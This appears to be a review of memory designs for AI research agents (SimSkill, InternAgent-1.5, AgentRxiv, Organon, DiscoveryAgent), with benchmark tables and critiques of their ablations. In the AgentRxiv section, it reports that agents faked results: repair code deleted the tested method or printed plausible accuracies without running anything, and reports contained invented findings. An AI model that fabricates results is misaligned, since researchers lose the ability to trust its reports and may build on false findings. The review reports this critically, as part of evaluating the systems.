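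A maintenance procedure looks for other problems once ten items have changed. The model compares the changed items with the whole collection, merges true duplicates, repairs links and removes items that newer ones have replaced. It does not remove items just because they are old.

In one round of maintenance, the model found two scripts that miscounted "teleports", which occur when SUMO moves a stuck vehicle further along its route. SUMO's output gives a running total, but the scripts added the totals from every time step. If the total had risen from 1 to 2 to 3, they would have reported 6 teleports instead of 3. In another case, a skill recommended a method of estimating road capacity without qualification, although a later passage in that skill explained that the method was unreliable when simulated drivers behaved deterministically. The model added this condition to the recommendation.

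### Success rates with and without memory

Liu, Wang and Bie froze the memory, so the agent could not add to its skills or pages, and gave it to three other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). They wrote two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. V1 covers ten areas, including road networks, traffic signals and emissions, and V2 is harder. Every task started in a fresh session. The baseline was plain Claude Code, the coding program SimSkill runs on, using the same model without SimSkill's memory, instructions or critic. Claude Opus 5 then reran the simulations and judged whether each task was complete and correct.

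| Benchmark and model | Solved with SimSkill, out of 40 | Solved with plain Claude Code, out of 40 | Median cost (SimSkill / plain) | Median minutes (SimSkill / plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38 | 34 | $0.78 / $0.49 | 18 / 11 |
| V1, GLM-5.2 | 30 | 31 | $1.02 / $1.47 | 15 / 32 |
| V1, Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 13 | $1.84 / $1.03 | 14 / 11 |
| V2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 19 | $3.93 / $2.92 | 77 / 80 |
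| V2, GLM-5.2 | 10 | 10 | $2.29 / $2.44 | 33 / 48 |
| V2, Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 0 | $2.16 / $2.35 | 15 / 33 |

Two of the models solved more tasks with SimSkill, but GLM-5.2 did not. Liu, Wang and Bie suggest that the benefit depends on how reliably a model follows long instructions, delegates work and acts on what it retrieves. In pilot runs with a weaker Claude model in charge, the system sometimes treated the action agent's report as the end of the task and skipped the critic and the memory update. Models also differ in how often they open the skills they have. Liu, Ji and colleagues found that Kimi, when free to choose, loaded curated skills 86% of the time, well above the other models they tested. Skipping steps or leaving skills unopened could explain the GLM-5.2 result, but the success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

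SimSkill usually cost more when it solved more. On V2, DeepSeek cost $203 in total with SimSkill and $157 without it, but less per solved task ($7.52 compared with $8.26). GLM-5.2 solved the same number of tasks either way, but cost $128 in total with SimSkill and $107 without it, even though its median cost was lower with SimSkill. None of these figures includes the 80 hours of practice with Opus 5.

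### Which store helped

SimSkill differs from plain Claude Code in its critic and retries as well as its memory, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of memory. On V1, Liu, Wang and Bie therefore also ran SimSkill with empty stores, as a stateless baseline, and with one store at a time.

| Tasks solved on V1, out of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
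| SimSkill with no memory | 34 | 16 |
| Pages only | 35 | 19 |
| Skills only | 37 | 20 |
| Pages and skills | 38 | 23 |

Memory therefore accounts for all four of DeepSeek's extra tasks and seven of Qwen's ten. The two stores' contributions add up exactly. For Qwen, pages alone added three tasks, skills alone added four, and both together added seven. Skills added one or two more tasks than pages with each model, which is too small a difference to show that skills matter more. The stores also aren't cleanly separated, because the skills contain some facts too.

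DeepSeek cost less to run with both stores than with either one alone. The median cost was $0.78 with both, $1.41 with only skills and $1.31 with only pages. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so this saving may not hold for other models.

The experiment does not show whether episodic memory contributed to the gain. No condition removed the episodes during practice, when they supplied the material for the other stores, or let the agent read them during a test. Liu, Wang and Bie cite earlier evidence that replaying raw experience fills the context window with irrelevant material. That concern is reasonable, but in the experiments with ARC-style puzzles, GPT-5.4 did much better with raw solutions than with lessons it kept rewriting. SimSkill also rewrites its library repeatedly, and a condition with access to the episodes would have shown whether useful details were lost.

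The ablation did not cover V2, where DeepSeek's gain was largest. On V1, the critic and the retries added nothing for DeepSeek, but plain Claude Code had already solved 34 of the 40 tasks. The critic and retries might account for some of the eight extra successes on V2, where the tasks are harder and a first attempt is more likely to contain a mistake.

### Whose experience it was

Opus 5 wrote the library and other models used it, so the tests show that a library written by one model can help another. This is useful because a company could use an expensive model for practice and a cheaper one for daily work. But Liu, Wang and Bie did not test Opus 5 with and without the library, so the tests do not show whether an agent improves through its own experience.

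They also don't show that the 80 hours of practice were necessary. Opus 5 presumably knew a good deal about SUMO from training, and notes written from that knowledge alone might also have helped the other models. Comparing the library with such notes would separate the value of the experience from the value of a stronger model's advice. Liu, Wang and Bie suggest testing snapshots of the library from different points in its growth, which would show whether the last 50 skills added anything to the first 100.

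Opus 5 was also the judge, so it might have overlooked mistakes that the other models picked up from its notes. As a second check, GLM-5.2 scored the V2 work of the other two models, allowing partial credit. DeepSeek averaged 0.940 with SimSkill and 0.891 without it, and Qwen averaged 0.728 with it and 0.674 without it. DeepSeek's median was slightly lower with SimSkill, which suggests that the library mostly prevented bad failures.

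### How new the test tasks were

Some of the V1 tasks are close to what the agent had practised. In one, the agent has to determine whether adding a road to a small network makes everyone's journey slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The library has a page about the paradox and a skill for constructing and verifying it in SUMO. In another task, the agent has to coordinate signals along a street using the tlsCoordinator tool, and the library has a skill for that tool.

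Some V2 tasks go further. In one, the agent had to estimate traffic between six zones in eight time intervals, or 240 unknown flows, from 24 traffic counts and some travel times. It could run only 15 simulations. The library had no method for this, so DeepSeek wrote one. It followed a strategy from memory for working within a limited number of runs. It used 12 simulations to build a fast approximation of SUMO, did most of its calculations with that, and kept three for the final runs. The agent had also read in a retrieved page that many different traffic patterns can produce the same counts, so it reported a range for each flow instead of a single answer.

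In another V2 task, the agent compared ways of redistributing shared electric scooters between docking stations. It planned the collection truck's route using a skill written for urban deliveries. Liu, Wang and Bie say that memory held no relevant page for this task, but their published inventory includes a page on station-based shared bicycles. If that page was already in the library, retrieval missed the item most likely to help.

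Liu, Wang and Bie chose these successful runs as illustrations, and DeepSeek might have solved the same tasks without memory. Still, the runs make it plausible that the library helps with new combinations of familiar work. However, all 80 tasks use the same program, commands and file formats that the agent practised with. Much of the library, such as the repaired map-download script, would be useless in a different simulator. Advice about limited simulation budgets or underdetermined estimates could carry over. Liu, Wang and Bie leave tests on other simulators and in other sciences to future work.

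## InternAgent-1.5: one memory design across several sciences

SimSkill's stores held knowledge of a single traffic simulator. In *InternAgent-1.5*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that many earlier scientific agents were designed for one discipline and that most kept no memory over long projects. Their system, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in February 2026, uses the same framework and memory design for chemistry, biology, climate science, power engineering and machine learning.

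### The discovery loop

The agent repeats a cycle of three stages. In the generation stage, it reads the literature and writes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the verification stage, it tests the plan by running code, a simulation or automated laboratory equipment. In the evolution stage, it uses the results to update its memory.

During generation, the agent can search a graph of knowledge extracted from papers and reports, not from its own runs. The graph's links can cross disciplines. For example, a class of chemical reaction is linked to a topic in biology because fats are esters that form from glycerol and fatty acids.

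During verification, the agent searches through many versions of a method. It picks a promising earlier version, changes it, tests the result and passes the score back to the versions it came from. An ordinary search of this kind keeps its branches separate, but InternAgent-1.5 can also consult a branch's history, borrow from a better branch when one stalls, or combine the best features of several. The search reuses past results within a project even without the separate memory system.

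### Procedural, episodic and semantic parts

Feng and colleagues call that system Structured Cognitive Memory. Its parts work over different periods:

| Part | Contents | Time scale | When the agent writes to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-procedural | Patterns of reasoning that worked, and diagnoses of those that failed | From one research question to later ones | After an investigation, from its full record | When planning complex research, at any stage of the cycle |
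| Task-episodic | The method tried, its measured results and a judgement of whether it was an improvement | Within one line of research | After every experiment | When revising a hypothesis |
| Semantic-knowledge | Principles, practical heuristics and a graph of the research directions explored so far | Across sessions | After each batch of experiments | When choosing the next research objective |

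The procedural part condenses the record *T* of an investigation into a summary of its steps, *f*<sub>proc</sub>(*T*). For a new question *q*, the program retrieves

$$S(q) = \underset{T}{\text{TopK}}\ \text{sim}\big(f_{\text{proc}}(q),\, f_{\text{proc}}(T)\big)$$

where sim measures similarity. The match depends on the steps and not on the subject. A question about climate could retrieve an investigation of drug targets if both required the agent to reconcile several databases. However, a new question has no steps yet, so the program has to infer them from its wording.

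The episodic memory keeps failures as well as successes. The program searches it by meaning and by exact words and, unlike SimSkill, puts the matching episodes directly in the context window.

Feng and colleagues list no measure of uncertainty among the contents of an episode, so the system could record a method that scored slightly better by luck as an improvement. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that scientific agents explicitly track uncertainty, though in their semantic memory.

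To write semantic entries, the agent pairs up the methods from a batch and compares their designs and results. Ten methods give 45 pairs. If two methods differ in one component and one performs much better, the model can infer that the component mattered and store this as a heuristic. The agent also gives each candidate objective *c* a novelty score based on the graph of earlier directions, *G*:

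$$\text{nov}(c) = 1 - \max_{x \in G}\ \text{sim}(c, x)$$

A candidate idea with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor scores 0.1. The score measures distance from earlier ideas, not merit. It would be of little use just after a change of field, because nearly any chemistry idea would look new compared with a graph full of climate ideas.

As written, the retrieval formulas return the closest few items without requiring a minimum similarity. An agent that moved to a new field with its old memory would therefore receive entries from the old field, even if they were irrelevant.

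### Scores on questions with known answers

Feng and colleagues first tested the system on question-answering benchmarks, which require searching and reasoning but no experiments. Using Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, it answered 86.1% of the questions in GAIA, a general test of web research and tool use. On the literature-research part of SGI-Bench, a scientific benchmark, it scored 37.7%, compared with 18.5% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, it scored 40.0%, compared with 38.0% for Gemini 3 Pro alone and 41.6% for ChatGPT Agent, another system that uses tools.

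Three of the tests have separate scores by science. Each cell below gives InternAgent-1.5's score, then that of the best comparison system overall.

| Benchmark and comparison | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond, GPT-5 | 84.2% / 84.2% | 79.6% / 76.3% | 96.5% / 95.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, Gemini 3 Pro | 30.6% / 26.1% | 30.7% / 34.7% | 34.2% / 32.7% |
| FrontierScience, olympiad problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% / 26.5% | 85.5% / 72.3% | 76.8% / 66.3% |
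| FrontierScience, research problems, MiroThinker | 10.3% / 8.2% | 22.0% / 8.5% | 3.7% / 5.8% |

InternAgent-1.5 had the highest score in most cells of the table, but no field gained consistently across the tests. Chemistry had the largest gain on the research problems but a loss on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA-diamond, the system answered four more of the 198 questions correctly than GPT-5. These tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of any difference came from memory. All the models tested are also well behind current ones.

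### Results on discovery tasks

In algorithm discovery, the agent starts with a published method and tries to improve its score. Feng and colleagues report the agent's results on six scientific datasets alongside those of their earlier system, InternAgent-1.0.

| Task | Measure | Published method | InternAgent-1.0 | InternAgent-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields of a chemical reaction | Variation explained, higher is better | 27.6% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
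| Energies of small molecules | Error, lower is better | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| Power flow in an electricity grid | Error, lower is better | 0.00473 | 0.00426 | 0.00318 |
| Forecasts of electricity-transformer data | Error, lower is better | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Cells' responses to genetic changes | Error, lower is better | 0.197 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| Activity of DNA sequences that regulate genes | Correlation, higher is better | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

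InternAgent-1.5 did best on every task, but it also had a better coding agent and a new search method, so memory may not explain its lead over InternAgent-1.0. It made smaller gains on machine-learning problems. In one, a model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 88.0% to 90.4% after it was trained on data from a pipeline the agent had improved.

The evidence is more mixed for empirical discovery, in which the agent tries to learn something about the physical world. The clearest numerical result is in climate science, where the agent designed a neural network that turns coarse temperature maps of China into detailed ones. Its error was 0.849, compared with 0.905 for a standard statistical correction and 3.166 for interpolation. The comparison included no other neural network.

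The agent narrowed 125 candidate genes to one possible drug target for liver cancer, GPR160. Another AI system had already reported this target, and Feng and colleagues present the result as a reproduction. A second case, in colorectal cancer, also reproduced an earlier finding. The agent searches published literature, so it might have found these answers there instead of working them out.

The agent also designed experiments on fluorescent proteins, and automated laboratory equipment carried them out. The measurements confirmed that a known protein was bright and folded reliably. The work shows that the loop can include physical experiments, but the finding about the protein was not new.

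In chemistry, the agent predicted the main product of a reaction correctly 86% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini 3 Pro. For by-products, it scored 62% and the best comparison model 49%. The reactions have known answers, so this test is closer to the question-answering tests, although Feng and colleagues count it as empirical discovery. They also had the agent modify a tuberculosis drug candidate on a computer, and it followed changes that human chemists had made.

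### What the memory contributed

Only the procedural part has an ablation with numbers. Feng and colleagues ran the system on GAIA's 165 validation questions with and without it:

| GAIA level | Correct without procedural memory | Correct with it | Tool calls without it | Tool calls with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easiest | 92.5% | 92.5% | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 84.9% | 89.5% | 23.5 | 21.2 |
| 3, hardest | 53.8% | 61.5% | 55.7 | 37.3 |
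| All | 82.4% | 86.1% | 22.7 | 18.5 |

The overall gain is six questions, which could partly be chance. The one-third drop in tool calls at the hardest level is more convincing. But GAIA is not a science benchmark, and Feng and colleagues don't say which earlier questions the stored procedures came from. If those questions closely resembled the test questions, the result would be weak evidence that the agent can adapt to different tasks.

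Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The full system scored 58.8% on GAIA with Qwen3-235B and 80.6% with o4-mini alone. Good results in many fields could therefore come mainly from the models' existing knowledge of each field.

Feng and colleagues compare the agent's scores with and without episodic memory over successive experiments on algorithm-discovery tasks. Scores rose smoothly with episodic memory, but without it progress was irregular or stalled, and the agent often returned to methods that had already failed. They don't quantify the difference. This is evidence that episodic memory helps within a project, but not that it helps with the next one.

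The only evidence for semantic memory is one example from forecasting. The agent began with the broad aim of improving a Transformer, a type of neural network. After several batches of experiments, it set narrower objectives, such as simplifying one mechanism within the network. This is consistent with learning from results, but there was no comparison run without semantic memory, and a language model might have narrowed the aim in much the same way without it.

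### A portable design and portable knowledge

Feng and colleagues show that the same kinds of memory store can serve several sciences. They report no test in which the agent used memory from one science on a task in another, so their results don't show whether the stored contents are useful outside the field they came from.

Two comparisons make the difference precise. Let *S<sub>b</sub>*(*M<sub>a</sub>*) be an agent's score in field *b* when it starts with memory from field *a*, and let *S<sub>b</sub>*(∅) be its score with empty memory. A memory design is portable if, in many different fields,

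$$S_b(M_b) > S_b(\varnothing)$$

The knowledge in the memory is portable if

$$S_b(M_a) > S_b(\varnothing), \qquad a \neq b$$

For example, a climate agent could use the same memory design as the chemist's agent and fill the same stores with notes on weather data and grids. Few of the chemist's notes would be useful to it.

Whether the knowledge carries over, or only the design, affects how much practice an agent needs in a new field. If only the design carries over, the agent would need practice like SimSkill's 80 hours in every field, whereas knowledge that carries over would reduce that practice. The distinction also affects whether fields should share a memory store. If lessons from physics mislead an agent in biology, separate stores would be safer.

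An agent may behave differently simply because it has notes to read, so a fair test of portable knowledge also needs a control with unrelated notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* gave agents working on energy forecasts either notes from earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Compared with no notes, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final result by similar amounts for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Relevant notes improved the first solution for three of the four models, but those three then took longer to find strong solutions than they did with unrelated notes.

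### Moving the memory between sciences

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between fields in *RecurSciBench*. They filled InternAgent-1.5's memory with modelling tasks from one science, froze it, and tested the agent on 20 new tasks, five from each of four sciences. The agent used GLM-5.3-Flash and attempted each test task up to three times, with and without the memory.

The memory contained records of experiments, which the agent retrieved when proposing ideas. In the original design, such records serve a single line of research, so this test was a more demanding use of them. Xu and colleagues did not test the procedural and semantic parts separately. They gave the agent reliable scores while it filled its memory, but none during the test.

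To combine tasks with different measures, they compared the agent's error *e* with that of a reference solution, *e*<sub>ref</sub>:

$$q = \frac{e_{\text{ref}}}{e_{\text{ref}} + e}$$

An agent with the same error as the reference scores 0.5, one with half that error scores 0.67, and one with no error scores 1. The table gives the average percentage change in this score relative to the agent with its initial memory.

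| Source of the memory | Physics tasks | Life-science tasks | Earth and space tasks | Chemistry tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | +6.6% | +0.6% | −1.5% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| Life sciences | +9.5% | −0.4% | −1.0% | +2.4% | +2.6% |
| Earth and space sciences | +3.7% | +1.2% | +1.2% | −7.6% | −0.4% |
| Chemistry | +5.4% | +2.1% | −4.6% | +1.8% | +1.2% |
| All four | +4.7% | +0.5% | +0.6% | −1.6% | +1.1% |

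Averaged over the single-science rows, memory from the same field raised scores by 2.3% and memory from a different field by 0.8%. Same-field memory helped more, as expected, but most of these changes are within the variation between repeated runs. The largest overall gain came from life-science memory, which raised the score from 0.490 to 0.500, a difference about equal to its standard error. Memory from those nine life-science tasks did better than memory from all 38 tasks, so more experience did not clearly help.

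The physics score was higher with every memory, but this is weak evidence for transfer because all five figures use the same initial runs, whose average was particularly uncertain. If those runs scored low by chance, any memory would appear to help. The clearest change in the single-science rows was a drop in the chemistry score with memory from Earth and space sciences, from 0.495 to 0.456, or a little over twice the standard error. Even this could be chance, since there are 16 such comparisons.

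InternAgent-1.5 also read the most tokens of the four systems that Xu and colleagues tested. Before learning anything, it read about 12 million per task, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 million for the others, and it had the lowest average score. The researchers ran it with a less capable model and a short search, so these results may understate what the full system can do.

Two of the other systems provide clearer examples of knowledge moving between sciences. After practising on chemistry, EvoScientist had a skill that required it to validate a model under the same conditions as the final test. On physics tasks that required predicting beyond the observed range, it usually applied the skill by holding back the end of the data for validation. Its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541, while its chemistry score did not change.

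After practising on physics, HyperAgents stored the lesson that simple, smooth models do better than complex ones on small scientific datasets. On a life-science task, estimating the chlorophyll in leaves from images, it then mixed a simple linear model into its more complex ones in all three runs, and each run did worse than every run without the lesson. Its life-science score fell from 0.499 to 0.481, a drop of about five standard errors, so the evidence for this harm is much stronger than the evidence for any benefit to InternAgent-1.5.

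Both lessons were general enough to apply in another science, but only EvoScientist's included an instruction to look at what the new task required. Xu and colleagues recommend storing the conditions under which a lesson is useful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes identifying which memories generalise as an open problem.

The evidence is better for transfer between similar tasks. In *MUSE*, moving memory from one scientific coding benchmark to another raised the share of correct programs from 44.3% to 62.1%, close to the 66.4% that the agent achieved with memory from the second benchmark itself. When the tasks differ more, the result may depend on the model. Insights from other kinds of coding helped GPT-5-mini replicate scientific results, but Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 improved only from 26.7% to 27.8% and Qwen3-Coder stayed at 21.1%.

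## Research records passed from one round to the next

A research project usually takes many rounds, and the results of one round affect what is worth trying in the next. An agent that remembers earlier results may do better on that project even if those results are of little use in another science, as with InternAgent-1.5. Three systems handle these records differently. AgentRxiv, from March 2025, is a server where agents post reports for one another. Organon, from October 2026, keeps a record of its own search and changes the record's form as the search goes on. DiscoveryAgent, from November 2026, keeps findings and code in separate memories for different agents.

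### AgentRxiv: reports on a shared server

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is a server modeled on preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. Each "laboratory" that uses it is a group of language-model agents that review the literature, plan and run experiments, and write a report. During the literature review, the laboratory searches the server for reports whose embeddings are close to its query.

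In the main experiment, the laboratory had to find prompting methods that raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the research. The laboratory wrote 40 reports in sequence, and for each one it read five of its own earlier reports and five ordinary papers.

GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt and 78.2% with the best method the laboratory found. In that method, the model answers each problem twice, once with little randomness and once with more. If the two responses are similar enough, the program keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Otherwise it prompts the model to reconsider.

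Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure without access to the earlier reports. The best accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten reports. The difference from 78.2% is at least 22 problems out of 500. Picking the best of many scores on the same problems favours methods that did well by chance, but it does so in both conditions. Three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, so the first run was not a fluke. A more serious weakness is that the laboratory without access apparently read half as many papers. Replacing the missing reports with five more ordinary papers would have made a better control.

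Three laboratories that worked at the same time and read one another's reports did slightly better than the three that worked alone. Their best results averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4%, and their best method reached 79.8%. They reached 76.2% after seven reports, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the seven are per laboratory, though, the three had written about 21 in total by then, so sharing saved time but hardly any work. Their 120 reports cost $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory's 40, partly because the laboratories sometimes ran similar experiments before they could read each other's reports.

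These scores are out of date because both models are far behind current ones. A prompting trick that helps GPT-4o mini with arithmetic may not help a model trained to reason at length. The problems with the reports themselves are more likely to last.

Many experiments failed completely because of bugs, and some reports gave invented results. When code crashed, the repair step sometimes deleted the method under test and left a placeholder, or wrote code that printed plausible accuracies without running anything. Schmidgall and Moor suspect the report-writing stage encouraged this, because it kept the drafts that an automated reviewer scored highest. They checked every accuracy by hand before publishing it. But the server makes a report available as soon as a laboratory uploads it, so another laboratory could build on an invented result before anyone checked it.

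### Making shared findings easier to judge

A reader can judge a shared finding more easily if the record separates what happened from what the agent made of it. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating research agents, represents each shared experience as

$$e = (d_e, f_e, c_e, u_e, \mathcal{F}_e)$$

where *d* is the observed result, *f* the proposed interpretation, *c* the conditions tested, *u* the remaining uncertainty, and $\mathcal{F}$ a set of references to the supporting records. The system also labels each experience as a problem or a positive result, and agents share both.

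The chemist's agent could use this format to record its copper slab calculation. The result is that the calculation converged with a mixing fraction of 0.15, and the interpretation is that metals need a smaller fraction. The conditions are one copper slab and one version of the program. The uncertainty is that the agent has tried no other material, and the references point to the input files and logs. An agent about to work on silicon would see that the advice hadn't been tested on it. The format doesn't prevent an agent from inventing a result, but another agent can check the result by following the references.

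Agents that share nothing can find improvements that cannot be combined. *AutoScientists* (2026) removed all communication and shared files from a team of six agents that were trying to improve the training of a small language model. Some of the agents made progress by separate routes, but their best programs were incompatible. The lowest error they reached was 0.9833, down from 0.998 at the start but about 0.006 higher than that of the full team, which could share. The isolated agents had only 50 attempts, fewer than the full team, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from sharing.

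### Organon: an agent that changes its own memory

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent of the same name on 21 problems where a computer can score each proposed solution, including programming-contest puzzles, code for graphics processors and geometric constructions. The agent starts with a working program and has 100 attempts to improve it. For each attempt, a worker agent edits one of the earlier programs and an evaluator scores the result. The system records the new program, its score, the evaluator's feedback and the program it came from, even when the attempt fails.

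After every few attempts, the main agent examines the record and may rewrite parts of its own system, such as how it chooses programs to improve or what it puts in the workers' instructions. A worker begins with no knowledge of earlier attempts except what the main agent gives it. Deciding what to give it is therefore a memory problem, and the agent worked on this problem in all 21 runs. Ahmed and colleagues sorted the resulting memories into nine kinds:

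| Kind of memory | Contents | Use | Tasks, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated lessons | Findings that the main agent condenses and keeps rewriting | Every worker reads them | 12 |
| Attempt reports | Each worker's account of its change | Later workers read them, often with the score | Most |
| Lineage history | How a program came about, and which edits workers have already tried on it | Workers editing that program read it | 7 |
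| Outcome digests | Recent attempts, with the gain or loss from each | Shows which kinds of change have worked | 7 |
| Elite knowledge | Code or reasoning from the best programs in other branches | Workers borrow ideas from it | 5 |
| Structured knowledge | Topic labels, measured gains, and the best result on each part of a task | The system uses it to choose programs and assign work | 5 |
| Measurements | Repeated scores and detailed test results | Ranking programs | 6 |
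| Solutions | The best solution itself, stored as data | Later attempts start from it | 1 |
| Search behaviour | How the agent spent its attempts and time | Finding faults in its own procedures | 6 |

The curated lessons are semantic memory, while most of the other records are episodic or are tables calculated from episodic records. The system's code can act directly on the structured knowledge and the measurements, unlike ordinary notes. On one contest task, for example, topic labels determined which branches counted as unexplored.

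### What to store, and whether it arrives

The agent often changed what it put in the records. On a database task, it first stored the last 2,000 characters of each worker's response, then switched to the first 6,000 because workers put a summary at the start. On another task, it began attaching the measured score to each report so that later workers could tell real gains from ideas that only sounded good.

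In a circle-packing task, the agent's records left out the most important information, the arrangements themselves. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent had stored only the programs that generated arrangements, and their output varied with elapsed running time. When it reran the best program, which had a recorded score of 2.628570, it got 2.627558 and then 2.628678. Each worker was therefore rebuilding the best arrangement instead of improving it. The agent then extracted the circles' positions and radii, checked that they were valid, and gave them to every worker. After 17 attempts with almost no progress, the score rose to 2.6350 in the next batch and ended at 2.6353. Two of the comparison systems still scored higher than Organon, at about 2.6360.

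In other cases, the agent had stored the right information but its workers never received it. On a task about planning a cleaning route, the digest copied the first line of each report, which was always the same statement about verification. Once the agent copied the line describing the change instead, it could compare its attempts and consolidate those episodes into a general rule. It found that changes to how the program constructed a route nearly always made the score worse, while changes to how it improved an existing route usually helped. It redirected the workers accordingly, and the next batch produced a better way of modifying routes.

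Two similar faults had simple causes. On one mathematics task, workers received a report's identification number instead of its text. On a contest task, workers wrote their topic labels in a format the software did not recognise, so the component that looked for new topics had no data. The agent discovered this second fault from its selection log, which listed no topics.

Other workers repeated ideas because the memory covered too little of the search. On the same contest task, each worker at first saw only the edits tried on its own starting program. Five of ten attempts then repeated one idea within a single line of descent. The agent extended the list to all of a program's ancestors, but four workers in neighbouring branches still tried the same idea, so it started checking for repetition across the whole run. Working in parallel caused a similar problem with the cleaning route, where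 four of eight simultaneous workers made the same change and all four made the score worse. The agent reduced the number of simultaneous workers to three and wrote each one's instructions just before it started, to include the latest results.

A language model found all of these faults by reading its own logs. On the database task, however, it never noticed that a formula for comparing opportunities to save time had the wrong sign.

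### Good results without a test of memory

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search systems, giving each the same language model and limit of 100 candidate programs. Organon did best on all ten contest tasks, with an average score 20.5% above that of EvoX, the strongest competitor. It also produced the fastest code on three of four graphics-processor tasks, but led on only one of three mathematical tasks. On the four computer-systems tasks, it tied for first once and led three times by about 1% or less.

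Organon's main agent also analysed results, built measuring tools and, on some tasks, scored the same program several times, none of which counted towards the limit. Some of Organon's advantage may have come from this extra work.

None of these results isolates the effect of memory. Organon ran once on each task, and in every run it changed both its memory and other parts of the system. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent's first change to itself, but that change typically came after four of the 100 attempts, so much of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without it. Ahmed and colleagues make no causal claim about individual changes and recommend repeated runs and controlled ablations.

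*LabBook* (2026) reports such an ablation for a similar kind of search. Its agent keeps a compact notebook, which it rewrites after every experiment, and a complete log, from which it chooses what to retrieve. The table shows the scores after 30 rounds on two of nine tasks. In the first, the agent places points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. In the second, it plans deliveries with time limits. Higher scores are better.

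| What the agent could use | Placing points | Planning deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and searchable log | 0.945 | 0.994 |
| Notebook and the best past experiment | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Searchable log, with the notebook wiped every round | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| Notebook only | about 0.633 | 0.667 |
| No memory | about 0.633 | 0.667 |

The notebook alone gave no benefit on these tasks, but it made the log more useful. Giving the agent the full history cost more than twice as much as the complete system and did not improve the overall result. The notebook alone scored low partly because the log contains the earlier programs, so an agent without it presumably has to write each program from scratch instead of improving the best one. The comparison still supports using short notes to direct an agent to exact records, as PlugMem does with links to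 its source episodes.

### DiscoveryAgent: separate memories for separate jobs

Organon's main agent decides what each worker should know, whereas DiscoveryAgent fixes which agent reads which records. A director agent tests one hypothesis per round by sending requests to other agents, such as one that searches the web and an execution agent that writes and runs code. The director reads the findings, which *DiscoveryAgent* calls empirical memory, and the execution agent reads the code notes, which it calls procedural memory. The code notes are largely documentation, so some of them would count as semantic memory in the sense used here.

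Both agents forget a good deal by design. The director's conversation restarts with each round, and the execution agent starts afresh with every request. A report of all findings so far goes to the director at the start of a round, and also to the agent that proposes hypotheses. Three further agents update this report when a round ends:

1. The *integrator* merges the new findings into the existing report and keeps every data point and technical detail from both.
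2. The *analyser* marks passages that could be combined. It rates the risk of losing detail in each case as low, medium or high, and lists what must survive.
3. The *refiner* makes only the low-risk changes and checks that the listed details are still there.

Suppose the chemist's report described the same copper slab twice, and also recorded that a mixing fraction of 0.3 failed and 0.15 worked. Combining the two descriptions would be low-risk. Replacing the two results with "smaller fractions work better" would be high-risk because the numbers would be lost, so the refiner would leave those results unchanged. The procedure addresses the kind of damage that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found when a model kept rewriting its lessons. However, the report keeps growing, so the director has to read more each round.

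The procedure preserves details whether or not they are true, because none of its three steps tests a finding against the data. In a study of immune cells, the agent treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". This compromised that round's conclusion, and the researchers discovered the problem only in a later audit. An integrator that keeps everything would have kept the false conclusion too.

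Negative results stay in the report, and some were useful in the same study. A computational biologist and the agent were looking for features of genes linked to autoimmune disease. In an early round, the agent found that the genes thought to cause disease did not influence more genes than their neighbours in the genome. After several such negative results, it proposed looking at "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which in turn regulate many others. These were more likely than other genes to be linked to autoimmune disease (odds ratio 2.91, or 2.44 in a later reanalysis).

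For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Code for 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one combined the two kinds of connection, and the DiscoveryAgent analyses did not support its prediction. This suggests that the accumulated results helped, but Claude Code also had no biologist to guide it and could not test its ideas.

### How well DiscoveryAgent did

The researchers tested DiscoveryAgent on two prediction tasks, using test data that the agents were not supposed to see. The first task was to classify variable stars from their changing brightness. Working without human guidance, DiscoveryAgent achieved a balanced accuracy of 86.2%. Kosmos, another AI system for research, scored 85.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A coding agent that was only prompted repeatedly to continue scored 84.1%, and a model built on features chosen by experts scored 83.6%. DiscoveryAgent ran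 for only four rounds, so its memory had little time to accumulate.

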